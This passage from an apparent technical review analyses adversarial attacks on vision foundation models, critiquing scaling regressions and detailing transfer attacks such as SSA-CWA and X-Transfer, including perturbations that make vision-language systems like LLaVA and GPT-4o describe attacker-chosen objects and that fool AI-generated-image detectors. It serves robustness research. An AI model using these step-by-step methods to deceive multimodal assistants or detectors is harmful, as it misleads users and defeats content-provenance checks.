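The data coefficient falls from −3.16 to −0.46 when the fit also includes model size. Larger models tend to have larger training sets (the correlation is 0.59), so the data coefficient in a fit without model size includes part of the effect of size.

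The amount can be worked out. On the logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase in data goes with a rise of about 0.216 in model size, or about 1.6 times as many parameters. The single-variable coefficient is the joint data coefficient plus the effect that comes with those extra parameters:

−0.46 + 0.216 × (−12.53) ≈ −3.17

Apart from rounding, this is the published −3.16.

Zimmerli and colleagues say they used principal component analysis (PCA) to make the two contributions separable. PCA replaces correlated variables with uncorrelated combinations of them. If a is the logarithm of data size and b the logarithm of model size, both rescaled to have the same spread, the two components are

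u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

A fit of the form c₁u + c₂v can be rewritten in terms of a and b:

((c₁ + c₂)/√2) · a + ((c₁ − c₂)/√2) · b

Every choice of c₁ and c₂ corresponds to one pair of coefficients for a and b, so the best fit is the same with or without PCA. The result would differ only if the team had dropped a component, and they kept both. Ordinary regression on the published results for the 36 models gives the same equation. It estimates how the success rate varies with data among models of equal size, but it can't show that data or size caused the difference.

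The estimate is also very uncertain. The joint fit explains only about 29% of the variation between models, and the 95% confidence interval for the data coefficient runs from about −3.7 to +2.8, which includes both zero and the original −3.16. Removing only ViT-MAE changes the coefficient to about +0.9, which would mean more data goes with slightly less resistance.

The coefficients also depend on how the study counts parameters. Refitting the same results with approximate image-encoder sizes, including 400 million parameters for PaliGemma, gives coefficients of about −1.4 for data and −16 for size. This fit explains about 40% of the variation. Size still has the larger coefficient, but the data coefficient is about three times the published one.

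### The same architecture with different data

Comparing CLIP models that share an architecture avoids most of these problems. The table lists the ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 models, which divide the image into square patches 32 and 14 pixels wide. Their image encoders have about 88 million and 304 million parameters.

| Architecture | Training data | Images (millions) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's web collection | 400 | 42.8 |
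| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 413 | 41.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 2,000 | 40.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 | 27.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web collection | 400 | 26.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 1,400 | 23.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 2,000 | 24.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP, full set | 2,500 | 24.3 |
| EVA02-L/14 | LAION and COYO | 2,000 | 18.5 |

The two MetaCLIP models were trained on data from the same source, and the larger set lowered the attack success rate by 2.8 points, or 3.5 points for each tenfold increase in data. For the two LAION models, the drop is about 2.5 points per tenfold increase. Both figures are much closer to the single-variable coefficient than to −0.46, so the joint fit probably understates how much these models gain from more data.

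The source of the images also matters. DataComp-1B has fewer images than DFN-2B or the full MetaCLIP set, but produced a slightly more resistant model. Training on DFN-2B, which was filtered for quality, gave better results than training on the full MetaCLIP set for colour changes (6.5% against 9.3%) but worse results for the most opaque circle mask (87.7% against 77.3%). Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects, which could explain the pattern, but they did not check which pictures it removed.

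The study treats EVA02-L/14 as another ViT-L/14 and attributes the low success rate of attacks against it to its mix of data sources. But EVA02 is a modified transformer, and it learned to predict hidden patches before its CLIP training. Any of these differences could explain its 4.6-point advantage over the best ordinary ViT-L/14.

BEiT v2, which is not a CLIP model, has two Base versions with 86 million parameters each. One had extra training on ImageNet-21K labels, which lowered the overall rate from 25.4% to 20.1%. The rate for one polygon mask fell from 77.9% to 49.9%, but the average for colour changes barely moved.

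### DINOv2 and the case for curated data

Attacks succeeded less often against DINOv2-g than against any of the other 35 models, although SigLIP 2 had about 70 times as many training images (counting WebLI's actual 10 billion). Zimmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that careful selection matters more than volume. To build DINOv2's training set, Oquab and colleagues typically retrieved the four most similar web images for each picture in their large curated collections. They measured similarity with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet-22K, so the selection favoured images similar to those later used in the test.

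All four DINOv2 models did 9 to 15 points better than the joint fit predicts. This would be expected if curation helps, but other models beat their predictions by as much without DINOv2's data, including BEiT v2-B, by 14.9 points. Attacks succeeded 20.1% of the time against BEiT v2-B and 37.2% of the time against an ordinary ViT-B/16 with nearly the same number of parameters and the same listed amount of data. Training methods can evidently make as large a difference as the one credited to DINOv2's data.

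DINOv2-g's lead over SigLIP 2 SO400M comes entirely from the masks:

| Category | DINOv2-g ASR (%) | SigLIP 2 SO400M ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random colour changes | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Circle masks | 13.4 | 35.9 |
| Polygon masks | 8.1 | 20.5 |
| Object manipulations | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| Corruptions | 9.6 | 16.7 |
| Style shifts | 17.9 | 4.0 |

Without the two mask categories, SigLIP 2 would be slightly ahead, averaging 9.2% against 10.0%. It does far better on paintings and sketches, which are common on the web and rarer in ImageNet.

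DINOv2's training may explain its resistance to masks. One network receives an image with some patches hidden and learns to match the features that a second network computes for those patches from the full image. This should help the model recognise partly covered objects. SigLIP 2 also uses hidden patches, but only in the last fifth of its training.

An experiment with ResNet-50 shows that a small model can learn to resist masks without a curated web collection. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 for three epochs (passes through the training set) on ImageNet images, half of them covered by a faint polygon mask. They tested it on ten classes with a different, more opaque mask. Accuracy was 26.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 87.2% for the fine-tuned one and 86.5% for DINOv2-B. The fine-tuned models resisted new shapes well but new colours less well, so their resistance was partly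 specific to the training masks.

The study also fits separate lines for models trained on web-crawled and other datasets, and the web-crawled line is about 6.6 points higher at equal dataset size. The lines exactly match the published results when the web group contains only the CLIP models and PaliGemma. This puts the four SigLIP models in the non-web group, even though their training set, WebLI, consists of web images. Moving them to the web group would leave no overlap in dataset size between the groups, since the largest remaining non-web set has 142 million images and the smallest web set has 400 million. The comparison therefore can't show what curation contributes.

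### Swin and a probable labelling error

Attacks on Swin-L succeeded 22.0% of the time, slightly less often than attacks on the much larger CLIP ViT-H/14. Zimmerli and colleagues list Swin-L's training data as ImageNet-1K alone and suggest that architecture and training may make up for a small dataset. That listing is probably wrong. In *Swin Transformer*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) report Swin-L only with ImageNet-22K pretraining, at 87.3% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. Their best model without that pretraining, a Swin-B, reached 84.5%. The study's Swin-L scored 86.6%, which fits a pretrained model much better.

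If so, Swin-L and Swin V2-L both had about 14 million pretraining images, so more data does not explain why Swin V2-L did better, at 16.8%. Nearly 90% of its improvement came from the masks. Circle masks fell from 18.0% to 9.5% and polygon masks from 36.0% to 17.0%, while no other category changed by more than 1.5 points.

### What the regression leaves out

Architecture can matter as much as a large change in model size. The study includes two ViT-L models with the same number of parameters, training data and input resolution but different patch sizes. The attack success rate was 31.8% for the model with 16-pixel patches and 39.7% for the one with 32-pixel patches. In the joint fit, a difference that large corresponds to a more than fourfold difference in parameter count.

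Input resolution is another omitted variable. Swin-L and SigLIP 2 SO400M received images of 384 × 384 pixels, while many of the smaller models received 224 × 224. No two models in the study differ only in resolution, so its effect is unknown.

How the team built each classifier also affects the result. The CLIP models used zero-shot matching, ViT-MAE and PaliGemma got a linear layer on frozen features, and models such as Swin had been trained on ImageNet labels throughout. Frozen features work poorly for some encoders. Oquab and colleagues note that MAE features need fine-tuning, and with only a linear layer ViT-MAE labelled 52.3% of unaltered images correctly. The attack success rate against it was 65.8%, the worst in the study, which may therefore be due more to the classifier than to the encoder. PaliGemma's high rate could have a similar cause, since SigLIP SO400M, which normally supplies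 its image encoder, had a rate of only 18.9% with its own text encoder.

Clean accuracy also varies widely, from 52.3% for ViT-MAE to 87.2% for Swin V2-L. The success rate counts only images that a model first classified correctly, so a less accurate model is tested on a smaller and probably easier set. SigLIP 2 SO400M classified 74.1% of the unaltered images correctly in this study, ten points below the figure Tschannen and colleagues report for the same size and resolution, and SigLIP 2 Base fell nine points short. One possible cause is the prompts, because SigLIP 2 was trained on lower-case text and the study does not mention converting class names to lower case.

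## Attacks crafted on web-pretrained CLIP models instead of ImageNet classifiers

Adversarial images made on a ResNet-50 might fail against a very large classifier because that classifier is hard to fool, or because the two models have different weaknesses. In the approximation from the first section, the target's gradient is small in the first case, and the angle θ between the target's and surrogate's gradients is large in the second. An attacker can't change the target's gradient but can reduce the angle by choosing a different surrogate. Many CLIP encoders pretrained on billions of web images are public, so attackers can use them as surrogates.

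A clean test would attack the same target with the same method and budget, changing only the surrogate from an ImageNet classifier to a CLIP model. Few studies do this. Brau and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations of ensemble attacks for ignoring how the choice of surrogates affects transfer. Existing comparisons suggest that replacing one ImageNet classifier with one CLIP encoder improves transfer only sometimes, while combining many CLIP encoders improves it a great deal.

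### Combining the gradients of many surrogates

An ordinary ensemble attack averages the gradients of its surrogate models, but these can have opposite signs, a problem researchers call gradient conflict. Suppose the gradient for one pixel's red value is +6 on one surrogate and −1 on each of three others. The average is +0.75, so the attack raises the value, even though this makes the image less effective against the other three surrogates.

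In 2024 a research team tested whether attacks keep improving as the number of surrogates grows, using ensembles of 1 to 64 ImageNet classifiers. Their attack, SSA-CWA, visits the surrogates in turn instead of averaging them. One round goes like this:

1. Make several copies of the current image with randomly altered frequencies, and average the first surrogate's gradients over them.
2. Scale the result to unit length, add it to a running total, and move the image a small distance β along that total.
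3. Do the same with each remaining surrogate, starting from where the previous one left the image.
4. Scale the movement over the whole round to unit length and add it to a second running total.
5. Move every pixel value one step according to the sign of the second total, and clip the image to the budget.

The order matters because each surrogate computes its gradient after the previous one has moved the image. Take two surrogates with gradients a and b, and ignore the momentum, scaling and clipping. Moving along a and then along b gives a total movement of about

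β(a + b) + β² · H_b a

where H_b is the matrix of second derivatives of the second surrogate's loss, which describes how b changes as the image moves. In the opposite order, the last term is β² · H_a b. Averaged over the two orders, the extra term is

(β²/2) · (H_b a + H_a b) = (β²/2) · ∇(a · b)

The product a · b is large when the two gradients point the same way, so the extra term, which simple averaging lacks, pushes the image towards places where the surrogates agree.

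### How success grows with the number of surrogates

The team used targeted attacks and found that the success rate rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of surrogates T doubles:

ASR = α · log₂ T + C

C is the success rate with one surrogate, and α is the gain from each doubling of the number of surrogates. If C were 4% and α were 8 percentage points, for example, 16 surrogates (four doublings) would give 4 + 8 × 4 = 36%. Gaining another 16 points, to reach 52%, would require 48 more surrogates, for a total of 64.

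The team also gave a theoretical reason why more surrogates should help. If the surrogates are random draws from a population of classifiers, the distance between the image that works best against the T surrogates (x̂) and the one that works best against the whole population (x*) shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Because the loss is flat around its best point, the excess loss grows roughly with the square of this distance, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Going from 8 surrogates to 32 should halve the distance and cut the excess loss to a quarter.

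The fitted line doesn't follow from this argument. If the excess loss is proportional to 1/T, each doubling halves the remaining gap, so the gains get smaller. The line instead adds α with each doubling and eventually passes 100%, which in the example above happens beyond 4,096 surrogates. The proof also assumes the gradient is zero at the best image, which is often untrue when the budget stops the attack early. The relation is therefore best read as describing ensembles of up to 64 surrogates.

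The assumption about the population matters more for foundation-scale targets. Adding ImageNet classifiers as surrogates gives a better estimate of the weaknesses they share, but this helps little if a web-pretrained target lacks those weaknesses. Of the 64 surrogates, 62 were trained only on ImageNet-1K, and the other two, a ViT-B/16 and a BEiT-B, were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

The study's first version reports that larger ensembles did not raise success against adversarially trained classifiers, which the team attributed to these targets coming from a different population. The revised version reports that the relation between ensemble size and success also holds for state-of-the-art defences. It is therefore unclear how similar the surrogates and target must be for the relation to hold.

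### ImageNet ensembles against web-pretrained systems

The team attacked four image classifiers and three open systems that take an image and text as input and produce text. All three systems have image encoders pretrained on web data. The table lists the encoders in their usual public releases.

| Target | Total parameters (billions) | Main image encoder | Encoder's pretraining images (millions) |
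|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | about 7 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 304 million parameters | 400 |
| DeepSeek-VL | about 7 | SigLIP ViT-L, about 316 million parameters | 10,000 (WebLI) |
| Phi-3-vision | 4.2 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 304 million parameters | 400 |

An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 judged that the system's description mentioned the attacker's chosen object and did not mention noise or poor image quality.

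All three systems were harder to fool than the ordinary classifiers. C was similarly low for all of them, so small ImageNet ensembles had little effect. Success still rose with the logarithm of T, but α varied widely between systems. Phi-3-vision was the most resistant, although it is the smallest and has the same kind of encoder as LLaVA-1.5. Neither total size nor the encoder's pretraining data explains its greater resistance.

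The greater resistance of these systems fits the idea that ImageNet classifiers are poor surrogates for web-pretrained encoders. But making a system name a particular object in a free description may also be harder than changing a classifier's label.

The team then switched to twelve CLIP surrogates, ranging from ViT-B/32 to ViT-bigG/14. Instead of a label, this version of the attack uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces for an image. It moves the image's embedding towards that of a picture of the chosen object:

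maximise (1/T) · Σᵢ cos( fᵢ(x′), fᵢ(x_target) )

Here fᵢ is the image encoder of surrogate i, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. At 16/255, these images made GPT-4o mention the chosen object 52% to 99% of the time, depending on the object. The summary figure is over 90% in the first version of the study and over 80% in the revised version.

GPT-4o's size and image pretraining are not public, so this result is weak evidence of how either affects resistance. In the first version, the team used the ensemble of ImageNet classifiers against the open systems and the ensemble of CLIP encoders against commercial ones, so we can't tell from the results how much of the higher success came from the surrogates.

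### X-Transfer: one pattern for every image

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested perturbations from both kinds of surrogate on the same nine targets. They used universal perturbations, meaning that the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. The attacker computes the pattern once and can then use it on any image without running a surrogate again.

Finding one perturbation that works across many images is harder than crafting a separate one for each image. Any universal perturbation can also be used on a single image, so the best image-specific perturbation within the same budget must do at least as well. If a universal perturbation fails, that therefore doesn't show that the target would resist an image-specific attack.

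X-Transfer looks for a pattern δ that changes the embeddings of as many images as possible, on as many CLIP encoders as possible. It picks k encoders from a pool at each step and minimises

(1/k) · Σᵢ cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x) )

averaged over a batch of images. The steps are:

1. Take 1,024 ImageNet images and add the current pattern to each.
2. Score every encoder in the pool and choose the k with the highest scores.
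3. Compute the cosine between each image's clean and altered embeddings on the chosen encoders.
4. Change every value in the pattern by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the average cosine, and clip it to 12/255.
5. Update the scores of the chosen encoders.

One pass through ImageNet-1K takes about 1,250 steps. The images need no labels, and their source makes little difference. Average success over eight test sets was 69.2% with ImageNet and 65.4% with COCO, another photograph collection. An attacker therefore doesn't need the target's training images.

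The encoders come from OpenCLIP, a public library. The Base pool has 16, four each of ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT-Base and ViT-Large. The Mid pool has 32 and goes up to ConvNeXt-XXLarge, whose image encoder has about 850 million parameters. The Large pool has 64 and adds encoders such as ViT-H/14, ViT-bigG/14 and EVA02-E/14-plus, which has over 4 billion parameters. Each attack step uses 4, 8 or 16 encoders, depending on the pool.

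### How the attack chooses its surrogates

The score for encoder i is

Rᵢ + √(2 · ln n / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of times the attack has chosen that encoder and n is the total number of choices so far. Rᵢ is a moving average of the encoder's cosines. A high Rᵢ means that the pattern has barely changed its embeddings, so the attack concentrates on encoders it has not yet fooled. The second term gives rarely chosen encoders another chance.

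Suppose that after 1,000 choices, the attack has chosen encoder A 100 times, with an average cosine of 0.8, and encoder B 10 times, with an average cosine of 0.5. Their scores are 0.8 + 0.37 = 1.17 and 0.5 + 1.18 = 1.68, so the attack chooses B next, even though B is easier to fool. If B's average cosine does not change, its score falls to about 1.03 once the attack has chosen it about 50 times in total, and A then has the higher score.

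With the Large pool, the attack most often selected ViTs, including ViT-H/14 models pretrained on large collections such as DFN-5B. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger encoders trained on more data are harder to fool. This is some evidence that the models themselves are resistant, but it concerns encoders whose gradients the attack used.

Choosing a few encoders per step saves a lot of computation. With the Base pool, using one encoder per step took 0.3 GPU-days and using all 16 took 8.0, with comparable success rates.

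The surrogate pool contributes more to attack success than the scoring rule does. Average success over the eight test sets was 48.4% with a single surrogate, 66.9% with surrogates chosen at random from the Base pool, and 69.2% with surrogates chosen by score. The pool alone therefore accounts for 18.5 of the 20.8 points gained.

A larger pool doesn't help every attack. ETU, an earlier attack on CLIP with a more specialised loss, succeeded 49.8% of the time with one surrogate and 48.2% with the Base pool and the same selection rule. Huang and colleagues conclude that X-Transfer's simple loss, which makes no assumptions about an encoder's design, is essential for benefiting from many surrogates.

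### Nine held-out encoders, two with over a billion parameters

Each target is a CLIP-type encoder used as a zero-shot classifier. The sizes below are for the image encoders in the public releases.

| Target | Image encoder (million parameters) | Pretraining images (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 38 | 400 (OpenAI) |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 56 | 400 (OpenAI) |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 86 | 400 (OpenAI) |
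| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88 | 400 (OpenAI) |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 93 | 10,000 (WebLI) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 304 | 400 (OpenAI) |
| CLIPA ViT-H/14 | about 630 | 1,400 (DataComp-1B) |
| MetaCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | about 1,840 | 2,500 (MetaCLIP) |
| EVA02-E/14 | about 4,350 | 2,000 (LAION-2B) |

The last two are foundation-scale classifiers in the strict sense and are much larger than the ResNet-152x4 used in the two 2021 studies described earlier. Those studies crafted a separate perturbation for each image, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

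None of the nine targets is in any of the pools, but some pools contain models similar to the targets. The Large pool includes EVA02-E/14-plus, which has the same image architecture as EVA02-E/14 and was also trained on LAION-2B. It also includes smaller MetaCLIP models trained on the same data as the MetaCLIP target. The Base pool is a stricter test because its largest encoders are ViT-L models and none of them was trained on MetaCLIP's data or WebLI.

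### ImageNet and CLIP surrogates on the same targets

The next table compares X-Transfer with earlier universal patterns. GD-UAP, TRM-UAP and Meta-UAP used ImageNet classifiers as surrogates, while C-PGC and ETU used OpenAI's CLIP encoders. Success is the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, averaged over the nine targets. If a method has several variants with the same type of surrogate, the table shows the variant that did best on ImageNet.

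| Surrogates | Method | ImageNet images (%) | CIFAR-100 images (%) | Average over eight test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-152 | GD-UAP | 24.3 | 72.4 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet GoogLeNet | TRM-UAP | 27.0 | 69.3 | 42.0 |
| Three ImageNet convolutional networks | Meta-UAP | 30.9 | 93.4 | 50.8 |
| CLIP ResNet | ETU | 13.8 | 53.5 | 25.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | C-PGC | 19.3 | 41.9 | 24.2 |
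| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ETU | 34.1 | 86.5 | 49.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | C-PGC | 40.4 | 82.9 | 51.6 |
| One CLIP encoder | X-Transfer without a pool | 31.2 | 88.3 | 48.4 |
| Pool of 16 CLIP encoders | X-Transfer Base | 56.0 | 97.5 | 69.2 |
| Pool of 32 CLIP encoders | X-Transfer Mid | 62.8 | 97.6 | 73.6 |
| Pool of 64 CLIP encoders | X-Transfer Large | 63.4 | 97.8 | 75.6 |

Patterns made on CLIP ResNets did worse than patterns made on single ImageNet convolutional networks, even though every target was a CLIP-type model. The methods differ, so the surrogates may not be the reason, but these results show no advantage from web pretraining alone for convolutional surrogates.

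Patterns made on a CLIP ViT-B/16 did much better, but the surrogate's architecture could explain much of that advantage. Seven of the nine targets are transformers, and Huang and colleagues found that convolutional surrogates transfer poorly to ViTs, while ViT surrogates can transfer to convolutional targets. The comparison doesn't include a pattern made on an ImageNet-trained ViT, which would help separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

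The CLIP ViT-B/16 results may also be too high, because that encoder is one of the nine targets. If the averages include it and the pattern fooled it completely, C-PGC succeeded on only about 33% of ImageNet images on the other eight:

(9 × 40.4 − 100) / 8 ≈ 33.0

That is close to the 30.9% for Meta-UAP, which used only ordinary ImageNet classifiers (DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and ResNet-50).

The large gain came from using many CLIP encoders. With the Large pool, X-Transfer had about twice Meta-UAP's success rate on ImageNet images. But X-Transfer had 64 CLIP surrogates while Meta-UAP had three ImageNet ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of web pretraining from that of the number of surrogates. Running X-Transfer on a pool of 64 ImageNet classifiers, such as those in the scaling study, would show how much of the gain requires web-pretrained surrogates.

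The budgets may not match either. Huang and colleagues used 12/255 for X-Transfer, but took the earlier methods' patterns from the official repositories or made them with the official code. GD-UAP, for example, normally uses 10/255. A gap of a few points between methods could therefore reflect a difference in budget.

### Does the logarithmic relation hold for X-Transfer?

X-Transfer's results allow a rough check of the relation from the scaling study. On ImageNet images, success rose from 31.2% with one surrogate to 56.0% with a pool of 16, or 6.2 points per doubling. Continuing that line gives

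31.2 + 6.2 × log₂ 32 = 62.2% and 31.2 + 6.2 × log₂ 64 = 68.4%

The measured rates were 62.8% and 63.4%. The line predicts the Mid pool well, but the last doubling added only 0.6 points.

One possible reason is that some of the 64 encoders in the Large pool are very similar. The pool includes three versions of ConvNeXt-XXLarge trained on LAION-2B and three pairs of ViT checkpoints saved one epoch apart. But the last doubling also added the encoders with over a billion parameters, so very large surrogates evidently did little for average success on ImageNet images. They may have helped more against the two largest targets, but an average over nine targets can't show this.

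### What the averages imply for the largest targets

Huang and colleagues report that X-Transfer beat the earlier methods on every target and test set. Their tables give only averages, but some are high enough to limit how well even the most resistant encoder could have done.

Meta-UAP's average on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, was 93.4%. Even if eight targets had lost all their accuracy, the ninth must have lost at least

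9 × 93.4 − 8 × 100 = 40.6%

of its own. So a pattern made on three ordinary ImageNet networks did substantial damage to every target, including EVA02-E/14, with over 4 billion parameters and 2 billion pretraining images. For X-Transfer with the Base pool, the same calculation gives at least 77.5%.

CIFAR-100 images are easy to attack because they are only 32 pixels wide and, once enlarged, have little detail to obscure the pattern. Even on these images, the pattern from AdvCLIP, another earlier method, removed less than 5% of the accuracy.

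The averages on ImageNet images are too low to give a limit. Meta-UAP's 30.9% would be possible even if the two largest encoders had lost no accuracy.

X-Transfer also has a targeted version, which pushes every image towards a text chosen by the attacker. The test adds that text as an extra class and measures how often the target model selects it. On CIFAR-10 with the Large pool, the success rate averaged 100.0% over nine target models and ten texts. Allowing for rounding, it must have been at least 99.5% on every model, including the two with over a billion parameters. On ImageNet images, the average was 57.2%.

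Huang and colleagues also tried adversarial patches, which replace part of the image and can change its pixels by any amount. On ImageNet images, the patch made with the Large pool removed 99.9% of the accuracy, so every target must have lost at least 99%. The patch made with the Mid pool removed only 54.9%, but the Large patch was made with half the penalty on patch size, so it may simply have covered more of the image.

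### Captioning systems built on larger encoders

Huang and colleagues report separate results for four systems that combine an image encoder with a language model. BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 use an EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, which has about a billion parameters and was trained on captioned web images. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which has 304 million parameters and was pretrained on 400 million images.

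The table shows how much the patterns lowered each system's captioning score on COCO photographs. The score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions written by people. The first two result columns show the best pattern of each kind.

| System | ImageNet surrogates (%) | One CLIP surrogate (%) | X-Transfer Base (%) | X-Transfer Large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 19.2 | 34.1 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
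| LLaVA | 11.1 | 17.2 | 21.0 | 29.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 |
| BLIP2 | 12.3 | 18.9 | 44.8 | 64.1 |

Attacks made on a surrogate unlike the target can give a misleading measure of the target's robustness, as they do for BLIP2. Against patterns made on ImageNet classifiers, BLIP2 seems about as resistant as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 and more resistant than OpenFlamingo, but it is the most vulnerable of the four under X-Transfer with the Large pool. Even with the Base pool, which has no encoder of BLIP2's size, X-Transfer did more than three times as much damage to BLIP2 as the best ImageNet pattern.

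The size of the encoder doesn't predict the damage. BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 have the same image encoder, but X-Transfer reduced BLIP2's score by more than twice as much as MiniGPT-4's. This may be partly because interpolation stretches the 224-pixel-wide pattern to 364 pixels for BLIP2 and 448 for MiniGPT-4, which smooths it more at the larger size. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also share an encoder and both take 224-pixel images, yet their results differ almost as much, so the rest of the system matters too.

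### Attacking systems built on the surrogate

CLIP surrogates have a clearer advantage when the target was built from CLIP. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, used public CLIP encoders to attack more than 20 systems for segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering. The largest image encoder among these targets has about 420 million parameters, so the results don't cover encoders with a billion parameters.

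The Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM) attack crafts a separate perturbation for each image. It lowers the cosine similarity between the surrogate's features for each patch of the clean image and the same patch of the altered image, at every layer. It needs no labels and no knowledge of the target's task.

At 8/255, images made on a CLIP ViT-B/16 reduced the score of SAN, a segmentation system with a ViT-L encoder, from 57.7 to 14.4 out of 100. The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

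Hu and colleagues also repeated the attack with encoders of the same architecture trained for classification instead of on captioned images. The adversarial images transferred much less well. This tests the effect of the surrogate's pretraining better than the comparison of universal patterns does, because the architecture and attack method stay the same. However, the comparison favours CLIP, since most of the targets inherited CLIP features.

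Architecture still makes a large difference among CLIP surrogates. The segmentation system FC-CLIP, which has a ConvNeXt-L encoder, scored 57.0 on clean images, 24.8 on adversarial images crafted on a CLIP ViT-B/16, and 0.9 on those crafted on a CLIP ConvNeXt-L. The 0.9 result may be close to a direct attack, because Hu and colleagues allow the target to contain the same pretrained encoder as the surrogate.

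Models trained without captions can also be useful surrogates. dSVA, an attack presented at ICCV 2025, trains a generator to disrupt the features of self-supervised ViTs. It targets both features from contrastive learning (as in MoCo v3), which mostly capture overall structure, and features from filling in hidden patches, which mostly capture local texture. Attacking both transferred better than earlier methods across several architectures.

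## Resistance to transferred images compared with resistance to direct attack

An attacker who has the target's weights can use any perturbation within the budget, including one made on another model. The best direct attack therefore succeeds at least as often as any transfer attack with the same budget. Against most classifiers, it succeeds close to 100% of the time. A low transfer rate against such a model only means that the attacker did not find the perturbations that work by using the surrogate. Adversarial training can lower the success rate of even the best direct attack.

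### Detectors built on DINOv2

The gap between transfer and direct attack can be very wide for models built on DINOv2. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors that classify images as real photographs or AI-generated, a two-class task rather than ImageNet classification. Each detector has a frozen encoder (CLIP, Swin or DINOv2) followed by two small trained layers. The encoders produce 1,024 numbers per image, which is consistent with the Large versions of CLIP and DINOv2 (about 300 million parameters each). The test set has 9,000 generated images and 1,000 photographs, and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

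Their main attack assumes that the attacker knows the encoder but not the layers on top of it. The attacker first trains a substitute for those layers. It maps image features, and CLIP's text features for "this image is real" and "this image is fake", into one shared space, so that each image lands near the correct text. The attack then changes the image over 14 steps to maximise

‖v − t_correct‖ − ‖v − t_wrong‖

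where v is the image's position and the two t's are the positions of the texts. Suppose a generated image starts at a distance of 0.3 from "fake" and 1.2 from "real", which gives −0.9. If the attack moves it to 1.1 from "fake" and 0.4 from "real", the value rises to 0.7, and the detector will probably accept the image as a photograph.

| Detector's encoder | Direct attack (%) | Attacker knows only the encoder (%) | Images made on another encoder (%) |
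|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100 | 100 | about 56 from Swin, 31 from DINOv2 |
| Swin | 100 | 99 | about 56 from CLIP, 28 from DINOv2 |
| DINOv2 | 62 | 56 | 8 to 10 from CLIP and Swin |

Images made on CLIP or Swin rarely fooled the DINOv2 detector, but an attacker with that detector's weights succeeded about six times as often. Images made on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector about three times as often as images made on CLIP fooled the DINOv2 detector. A large angle θ between the two models' gradients can't explain this difference, because in the approximation from the first section the angle is the same whichever model is the target. A smaller gradient in the DINOv2 detector could explain it, and would also fit the lower success of the direct attack.

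Musso and colleagues similarly suggest that DINOv2's training produces a smoother loss surface. They also credit its register tokens, extra inputs that stop a few patches from taking on unusually large values. They did not measure smoothness or compare versions with and without the tokens.

### Direct attacks on DINOv2 from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters

The 62% is probably low for a direct attack. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) attacked DINOv2-S (21 million parameters) with 50 steps and a budget of only 3/255. The model's accuracy on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs in 20 classes, fell from 94.89% to 0%. The task and model size differ from those of the detectors, so the number of steps may not be the only reason for the stronger result.

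The team compared three sizes of DINOv2 on image retrieval instead of classification. Given a photograph of a building in Oxford, the model has to rank a collection so that other photographs of the same building come first. The score is mean average precision, which is 100 if every matching photograph ranks above every non-matching one. The attack alters the given photograph to make its features as different as possible from those of the original.

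An earlier study had run a similar attack on four sizes, including DINOv2-g. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, change an image's features without using the layers that perform the final task, so one altered image can disrupt classification, segmentation and retrieval together. They fixed the overall size of the perturbation at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels. That corresponds to a root-mean-square change of

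255 / 10^(40/20) ≈ 2.6 levels

which is close to what a budget of 3/255 allows. The table gives retrieval scores before and after the attack, on the easiest of the test's three settings.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | 2026 study, PGD | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 21 | 84.5 → 0.5 | 82.1 → 0.6 |
| DINOv2-B | 86 | 88.2 → 0.5 | 85.7 → 1.6 |
| DINOv2-L | 300 | 88.9 → 0.5 | 87.9 → 1.0 |
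| DINOv2-g | 1,136 | – | 85.2 → 7.4 |

In retrieval, increasing model size from 21 million to 300 million parameters gave no useful protection. DINOv2-g, which had been the most resistant of 36 models to masks and corruptions, did somewhat better but still lost 91% of its score. The attack that does not use the final task also works on classification. With a linear layer trained on ImageNet, DINOv2-B correctly labelled 90.5% of images in Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, before the attack and 0.2% after it.

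### Better transfer attacks on DINOv2

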